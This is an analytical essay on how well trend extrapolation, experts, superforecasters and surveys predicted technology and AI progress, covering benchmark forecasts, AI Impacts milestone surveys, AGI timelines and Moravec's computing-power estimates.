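| Trend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52% |
| Experts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 38% |

The experts in this invented example do better on both the easy and the hard questions, but their overall score is 14 points lower because most of their questions were hard. Researchers who compared only the last column would recommend the wrong method.

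Mullins's sample has a similar imbalance. Half of the quantitative trend forecasts came from a single United Nations report on urban and rural population. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, an early use of its Delphi questionnaires, which asked about things like automatic "high-IQ machines". The difference between 49% and 17% therefore largely reflects a few documents about different subjects. Scores also varied widely within the quantitative method. A NASA report on space technology scored 68%, the population report 43% and a report on agriculture 20%, hardly better than RAND's experts.

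The fairest comparison in the sample is between two NASA reports from the mid-1970s, both about space technology up to 2000. Forecasts succeeded 68% of the time (19 of 28) in the report that used quantitative trends and 41% of the time (15 of 37) in the one that used qualitative trends. Because the reports cover similar subjects, this is some evidence for using numbers. It is little evidence on whether trends outperform experts, because specialists in each technology wrote the quantitative forecasts and may well have adjusted them using their own judgement.

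Fye and colleagues' study is less vulnerable to this problem. It covered only technology, so it did not compare population counts with inventions, and it recorded each technology's type, maturity and complexity. If quantitative methods had scored well only because people used them on mature or simple technologies, accuracy should have varied with these attributes. But the categories are broad, and two equally mature technologies can differ greatly in how steadily they improve. Forecasts about computers and robotics were also more accurate than others, and the team could not explain why, so some differences in difficulty probably remained.

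Forecasters can use a quantitative trend only if someone has been measuring the technology for years, and such technologies are probably easier to predict by any method. Recording extra attributes cannot fully remove this more basic problem. Fye and colleagues' result still helps someone decide which published forecasts to believe, since a dated prediction based on a measured trend was more likely to be right. It is much weaker evidence that the experts would have done better by extrapolating, because many of their questions may have had no measured trend to extrapolate. The comparison of 2019 energy costs is smaller, but it avoids this problem by testing both methods on the same technologies.

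## What experts and forecasters predicted for AI benchmarks

Benchmark forecasts avoid most of the grading problems that affect old lists of predictions. Forecasters give a number for a fixed date, often with a range, and anyone can check the best score when the date arrives. But for a new benchmark, they may have only two or three scores from the past year to extrapolate from, compared with decades of data for solar prices.

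### A record that jumped in one day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters competed for $5,000 in prizes per benchmark on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two benchmarks tested language models. MATH uses problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU uses multiple-choice questions from exams at secondary-school to postgraduate level. A third benchmark tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could recognise small images altered to fool it.

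For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were far into the upper tail of the forecast distributions. The errors on the two vision benchmarks were smaller. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than predicted, and progress on altered images was somewhat slower.

The size of the MATH error depended heavily on the date. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on 30 June, the day the forecast was for. The previous record was about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly double the best score and would have seemed too optimistic. The forecasters' central guess was therefore more reasonable than it looks. Their worse mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump of this size, because such jumps had happened before. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting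 the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

Hypermind's software may have contributed, because it limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Samotsvety used software without this limit and gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

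Nobody had recorded forecasts from AI researchers for the same questions. Steinhardt suspected that the typical researcher would have done even worse, partly because Hypermind's long-range MATH forecasts had seemed surprisingly high to him. At least one person had told the group that built MATH that the benchmark was pointless because its problems were too far beyond what AI could do.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate overall. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, when the best MATH score was 69.6%. That was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were close to the middle. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was slightly more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

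Steinhardt had looked at the overall trend and at specific ways in which models might improve, such as greater size and better prompting. Steinhardt estimated that these improvements would add about 14 percentage points on MATH, but the score rose by almost 20. Steinhardt had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The final forecast still came out slightly too high because it also drew on the overall trend. Results on two benchmarks over one year can't show that combining these methods works in general, but they do show that Hypermind's forecasters could have done much better on MMLU with the information available at the time.

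### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate groups of experts and generalists to compare, which Steinhardt did not. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved others' forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

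The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. The last outcome, a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students, happened in July 2025.

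| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the probabilities given to results at least that good, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50% over many questions. Both groups averaged well below that, the superforecasters much further than the other group. But four questions are a small sample, and the same advances in language models raised performance on all of them, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four independent ones.

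The AI experts may also have had better information. Minerva's MATH record appeared just as the tournament was starting. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% in their first round of forecasts, then raised their forecasts later. Steinhardt thinks many of them had not accounted for Minerva at first. The AI experts started higher, perhaps because they already knew about Minerva, so part of their early lead may have come from following the field more closely rather than from better judgement about where it was going.

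The forecasters made the opposite error about climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

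In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon removal. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Correcting every forecast for excessive caution would have made the climate forecasts worse, as with nuclear costs.

### People against simple rules

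The institute also compared the tournament's participants with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. They did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, so carelessness alone does not explain the result.

The participants' median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but no such evidence that it beat the trend. This is probably the most favourable result for extrapolation among the studies that include AI, because the study compared the rules with recorded forecasts by selected people on the same questions.

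The comparison, however, covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI. Many are about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. For example, a no-change forecast that no country will use a nuclear weapon is usually right, and a person who gives nuclear use a 3% chance scores slightly worse every time it doesn't happen. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change forecast must have done badly, because scores rose even faster than people expected. Its good overall result must have come from the other questions. The trend rule may have beaten people on the AI questions too, but the pooled result can't establish this.

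Some participants knew the trends in AI and decided not to extrapolate them. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, describes their reasoning about training efficiency, meaning how much less computing power a system needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy at recognising images. Efficiency had improved 44-fold in about seven years, or roughly 72% a year. One team calculated that, at this rate, the total improvement would reach 382-fold by 2024 and 9,768-fold by 2030. Others thought such rapid gains were hard to sustain and would return to a more ordinary rate. Between 2024 and 2030, the superforecasters' low and high forecasts implied growth of 23% and 58% a year, and the experts' implied 41% and 70%, all below the earlier 72%.

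The other forecast was of spending on the largest training run in 2024. Superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million, although the research group Epoch AI estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. The forecasters had reason to doubt extrapolation, because they had seen it fail before. One team noted that an older trend implied the largest run would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Costs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years. Even so, the forecasters concluded too readily that spending would stay low.

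### Metaculus forecasts that followed trends too far

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI for a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias towards faster or slower progress, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers researchers would publish.

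Of the 32 benchmark questions, 14 resolved in the fifth of the forecast distribution that represented the fastest progress, where well-calibrated forecasts would put six or seven. Many of these errors seem to have come from assuming that the current record would stand. In early 2021, for example, forecasters predicted that the top score on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, would be 57.4 that June, with a 50% chance of falling between 57.3 and 57.6. The actual score was 58.7, in line with several years of steady improvement, so extrapolating that trend would probably have worked better than waiting for news of the next record.

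Trend extrapolation worked badly for predicting the number of papers. The median forecast was too high on 15 of the 17 questions about how many would appear. The crowd expected about 9,600 new papers on language processing in the year to January 2022, apparently assuming that exponential growth would continue, but researchers posted about 8,100. Among the computing questions, the largest relative error was for graphics-chip performance per dollar. Chip prices rose during the pandemic, and by January 2022 a dollar bought only about a third as much performance as the crowd had predicted. A fixed trend rule would also have missed the price rise.

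Prieto also found that forecasters were only slightly more accurate than someone who treated every permitted answer as equally likely. They scored worse than Metaculus forecasters usually do on numerical questions, even though there was prize money. The questions may have been unusually hard, or forecasters may have put less effort into them. Some questions were also poor measures of AI progress. Several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the type of chip used to train AI.

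### Good benchmark forecasts and bad revenue forecasts

The most accurate benchmark forecasts came from an open survey. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict several measures of AI for the end of that year. 421 people took part. Epoch AI reports these results, with starting scores that include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024:

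| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

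On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by about 10 percentage points on average, while a no-change forecast would have been off by about 30. The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Some had reasoned that scores usually get close to the maximum once they start climbing quickly.

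The survey's FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but it would have been a large underestimate if everyone had answered before o3 was announced. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% at the end of 2024 had already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

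The respondents were also far from typical, since half expected machines by 2030 that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected such machines later forecast about as accurately, even though a year of rapid progress might have favoured the first group. This may be because someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly while doubting that high scores will soon lead to machines that can do everything.

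The forecasts of revenue were much worse. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on figures from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

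The survey's forecasts of the risks from AI were mixed. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own assessment of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The survey's success on benchmarks therefore did not extend to every measure of AI's effects, although most of these other questions had much less past data to extrapolate.

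### Forecasts that results overtook within months

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025, taking more care over who answered than a self-selected survey, which can easily attract enthusiasts. LEAP surveys the same groups about once a month, so researchers can see how forecasts change and, eventually, who was most accurate. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Members of the public also answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of IARPA's tournament, and the others had a strong record on a public forecasting site.

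The panel had much better credentials than the AI Digest asked for, but its early benchmark forecasts were much too low. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming tasks, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

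That score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added just two problems to what AI systems could collectively solve. Each problem is worth almost seven points, so the 33% score could partly reflect luck. But the 14% forecast amounts to about two correct answers, and luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

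The panel also underestimated FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts forecast saturation by the end of 2030. But the best score was 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Benjamin Todd, an AI writer on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% a year earlier.

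The panel's forecasts of time horizons, made in April and May 2026, allow a more recent test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures these horizons on software tasks. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, superforecasters' was 3.5, and the public's was 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while people were still answering. The result was 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to what experts had forecast for December.

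The experts' forecasts also implied a slowdown. A time horizon that grows from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. But when the same survey asked what year it would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030. The superforecasters said 2028, which is much closer to the trend implied by their own forecast for 2026, and the public said 2037. The experts may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, or they may not have checked their two answers against each other.

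### Who was most accurate

Todd compared forecasts by different groups with about 18 months of progress up to October 2026, and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Events they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd also thinks *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, did well, with progress moving at 70–90% of the speed it described.

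AI companies' revenue exceeded some of the boldest forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast, for a somewhat broader group of companies, was $225 billion by the end of the year, and may prove too high.

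This scorecard is informal because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and some of the company leaders' statements were public remarks without probabilities. Leaders can also see their companies' unreleased models, so their accuracy does not show that outsiders with the same information would have done worse. Above all, rapid progress makes optimists look skilful, just as falling wind costs favoured experts who had given low forecasts. The same optimists could have looked wrong if progress had slowed in 2025.

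The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts usually gave similar forecasts, and that experts tended to expect more progress when the two groups disagreed. On the 2026 time-horizon forecasts, however, superforecasters expected slightly more progress than experts by the end of the year and expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or they may just have taken more notice of recent time-horizon results, which were easy to find by 2026.

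### Were the accurate forecasters reading trends?

The reasons people gave offer some support for this. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who forecast an RE-Bench score between 0.9 and 1.2, a range that included the actual result of 1.13, were more likely than others to mention past rates of improvement. People with lower forecasts mostly gave little reasoning. The median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, and Epoch AI suggests that many respondents did not extrapolate at all. Some just thought the tasks sounded hard, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might draw attention to the dangers. However, only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, so the evidence is limited.

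Todd followed trends but still underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older rate. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate. Todd had also thought of benchmark scores as rising in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. Todd says that, with both mistakes corrected, the forecasts were more accurate by the end of 2025.

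Benchmark scores can't keep doubling because they can't exceed 100%, so a rule for extrapolating them has to account for that limit. One way is to extend the trend in the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, which produces an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 100%.

Applying this rule to FrontierMath at the end of 2025, when the best score was 40.7%, would have given very different forecasts for September 2026 depending on the starting point. The trend from o3's 24% a year earlier leads to about 55%, far below the actual 94%. Starting only weeks earlier, from the 2% record that stood just before o3, raises the forecast to about 90%.

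## What experts predicted for dated AI milestones

Questions such as "when will AI solve a famous open problem?" usually have no past data series to extend, so most forecasts come from asking people. The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024.

### How three answers become a date

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which covered six conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The December 2024 survey had over 1,000 respondents, according to Todd.

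Sarma and colleagues warn that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. In 2023 the organisers kept the invitation vague and offered $50 to everyone who took part. They looked for signs that respondents had unusual views, and found none that would change the results much.

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Half gave the number of years until the chance of the task being feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

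This date can differ from the typical respondent's own, as in this invented example with three researchers:

| Chance that the task is feasible within | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Researcher B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Researcher C | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Average | 24% | 45% | 63% |

The average reaches 50% after about 25 years, rather than the 20 the middle researcher expects, because C's doubts lower it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The choice of curve matters most for distant dates. If the average reaches 50% after 90 years, half the respondents never gave a probability for any year that far away, so their probabilities for that date come from the fitted curve.

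### Which milestones came early, and which late

Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, compared the early surveys with what happened. The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, but only because their errors went both ways. AI improved more slowly than they expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. The 2022 respondents did worse. They thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay, or answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

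The 2023 respondents were badly wrong about mathematics, predicting that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the milestone almost certainly took about three years.

Many other milestones can't be graded yet. The 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040. Some tasks have no agreed test, such as offering phone banking "without annoying customers more than humans". Another task is to translate from a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document, and someone would have to find or stage such a case to test it.

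The definition of "feasible" also makes it harder to identify milestones that came later than predicted than those that came earlier. A milestone was clearly feasible if a lab has reached it, but if no lab has, it may be that none could or that none tried. A list of graded milestones will therefore tend to contain too many that came early, and the surveys' forecasts may be somewhat less biased towards slow progress than they appear.

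### How far the dates moved

AI Impacts asked about human-level performance in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. The other asked when they could do the same for every *occupation*. Grace and colleagues give these aggregate forecasts:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
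| All tasks, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for all tasks moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released during those 14 months. The 2023 survey included more conferences, but respondents from the original two had much the same views as the rest, so the change of sample doesn't explain the shift.

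Forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which people who had also answered in 2016 moved their 50% date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, while forecasts for several nearer milestones moved earlier. The later date for human-level AI could be due to chance, because few people answered both times. But respondents do not seem to work out their long-range dates from their short-range ones.

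Public forecasters changed their minds even more. The median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

### The same question in different words

Respondents asked for probabilities by fixed years put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 34 years away, while those asked for years at fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to the two versions of the question, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and Grace and colleagues give them equal weight to arrive at the published date of 2047.

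The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still, at 69 years in the 2023 survey and more than 60 in each of the others. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Slow adoption shouldn't explain the gap either, because respondents were told in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category of answer was computer and mathematical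 work. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

Forecasts also varied with who was answering, though less than with the wording. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do all tasks 11 years sooner than the others did. Neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference.

These effects make any single predicted date hard to trust. They matter less for changes over time, because AI Impacts kept the wording nearly constant. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

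### A Millennium Prize problem, 28 years early

One task in the surveys was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for each of the seven since 2000. In 2023 the respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing this task by 2050. Todd reports that the median date in December 2024 was about 2054, or roughly 30 years away. In September 2026, 21 months after that forecast, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

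We can't tell from the median alone how unlikely respondents thought such an early solution was. The 2023 survey also covered 39 tasks, so even good forecasters would probably have been far off on a few, and it is easy to pick out the worst miss afterwards. But the error on publishable theorems was nearly as large, so respondents seem to have misjudged mathematics as a whole, not just one problem.

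Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, though not by 2026. LEAP, the expert panel whose benchmark forecasts were also too low, considered the question in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. Bazir gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20%. A straight line between the two forecasts reaches 50% in about 2037, 17 years earlier than the survey's median. Some of that gap must come from LEAP's easier question, which also counted substantial assistance. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2040 at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more.

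Todd gave the milestone a 7% chance of being reached by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance in late December 2024 that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem. This question had no date, so the forecast may be less bold than it first looks. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in about 25 years. If they continued at that rate, and AI became able to solve one in 2054, AI would have about a 30% chance of solving the next one before they did. A 40% chance corresponds to AI gaining that ability in about 2047. This very rough calculation suggests that the Metaculus crowd and the surveyed researchers may not have been far apart.

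### Would a trend have done better?

Forecasters in 2024 had no series of AI solutions to Millennium Prize problems to extrapolate. The closest substitute was the FrontierMath benchmark, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% that December. Two scores so close together in time are almost useless as a trend, and many of the surveyed researchers may have answered before o3's result came out.

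A forecaster could instead have assumed that progress on FrontierMath would match progress on an older benchmark. The best score on MATH, the set of competition problems, rose from about 7% in January 2021 to 69.6% in June 2023. If the log of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grew at the same yearly rate on FrontierMath, starting from o3's score, the score would reach nearly 80% by September 2026 and 90% in spring 2027. The actual score in September 2026 was 94%. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because someone in 2024 might have chosen a benchmark with slower progress or doubted that progress on school competitions would carry over to research-level problems.

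It also leaves the hardest step to judgement, because a high FrontierMath score doesn't mean that AI has solved an open problem. Someone who expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved in 2027 could still have reached the survey's date of 2054 by allowing another 27 years. Allowing ten years would have given 2037, which is still too late but much closer. AI needed almost no extra time, as the 94% score and the Navier–Stokes solution both came by September 2026. So a trend in 2024 could probably have improved the forecast, mainly by making people say how long they expected the last step to take and why, which the trend itself could not show.

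The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes trends suggesting that AI could do research-level work in specialised sciences within a few years, but notes that particular abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

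### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

The milestone people most want a date for is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

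The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s. Both groups were forecasting when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it does.

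Some other forecasts are much earlier. Metaculus' median was 2033 a year before LEAP's survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Part of this spread comes from definitions. LEAP's definition of AGI doesn't require a body, whereas the AI Impacts question covers every task, including physical ones, so its date should be later. Yet the AI Impacts respondents in 2023 gave a date of 2047, three years earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave in 2026.

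The agreement on 2047 to 2050 does not confirm the forecasts, because the groups answered different questions. The AI Impacts date would have been about 2040 or 2057 if its organisers had used only one of their two wordings. Many of the forecasters also read the same research and each other's forecasts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

It is too early to tell whether a forecaster who says 2033 is more accurate than one who says 2050. Their forecasts on shorter-term questions might eventually show who is more accurate, but in the AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who gave early dates scored about the same as people who gave late ones. The only part of the AI Impacts forecasts for human-level AI that has come due is the 2016 survey's 10% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2025. They could not, so the forecast gets a very good Brier score of 0.01, but a forecaster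 who thought such machines were impossible would have scored even better.

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked people at a London lecture series when machines would reach roughly human-level intelligence, and most said in 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, so the majority was right. Anyone who expected it by 2000 was wrong, but the result doesn't show whether a forecast of 60 years was better than one of 200.

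## Extrapolating computing power to predict AI

Human-level AI has no past arrivals from which to extrapolate, but the price of computing has a long record, so some forecasters estimate how much computing such AI would need and when someone could afford it. The argument has five steps: computing gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, they use more computation to train their largest models, the models make fewer errors, and useful abilities appear. A forecast can be right about the price of computing and still be wrong by decades about when human-level AI arrives if a later step fails.

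### The price of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) extrapolated from a century of falling computing prices to predict that machines costing about $1,000 would reach this speed in the 2020s.

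This part of the forecast held up very well, missing by a factor of about two after 27 years. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card went on sale for $999 in January 2025 and does about 56 trillion arithmetic operations a second at standard precision, and more at the lower precision common in AI. The comparison is approximate because instructions and arithmetic operations are slightly different units, and the price doesn't include the computer the card needs.

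Moravec overestimated the speed of the trend, which seemed to have accelerated from doubling every two years to doubling every 12 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the doubling time for AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.7 years since 2023. Engineers had been too pessimistic. Moravec recalls that many of them warned in the mid-1970s that chip progress was about to end, and that similar warnings appeared in 1996. Moravec chose these examples, but extrapolating the trend clearly predicted chip progress better than people who knew the obstacles in detail.

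Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), but with a much larger estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which cost $699 that year, did about 30 trillion operations a second at standard precision, so Kurzweil was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred.

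The two estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200, and price data can't show which is more accurate. Moravec's own estimate also rose, from 10¹² operations a second in 1974 to 10¹³ in the mid-1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s, after he switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*).

The dates changed mostly because of money. In 1974 Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars. When no such effort came, he assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do the work of one person. That assumption proved wrong because developers now spend far more than $20 million training a single model, then run copies of it for millions of customers.

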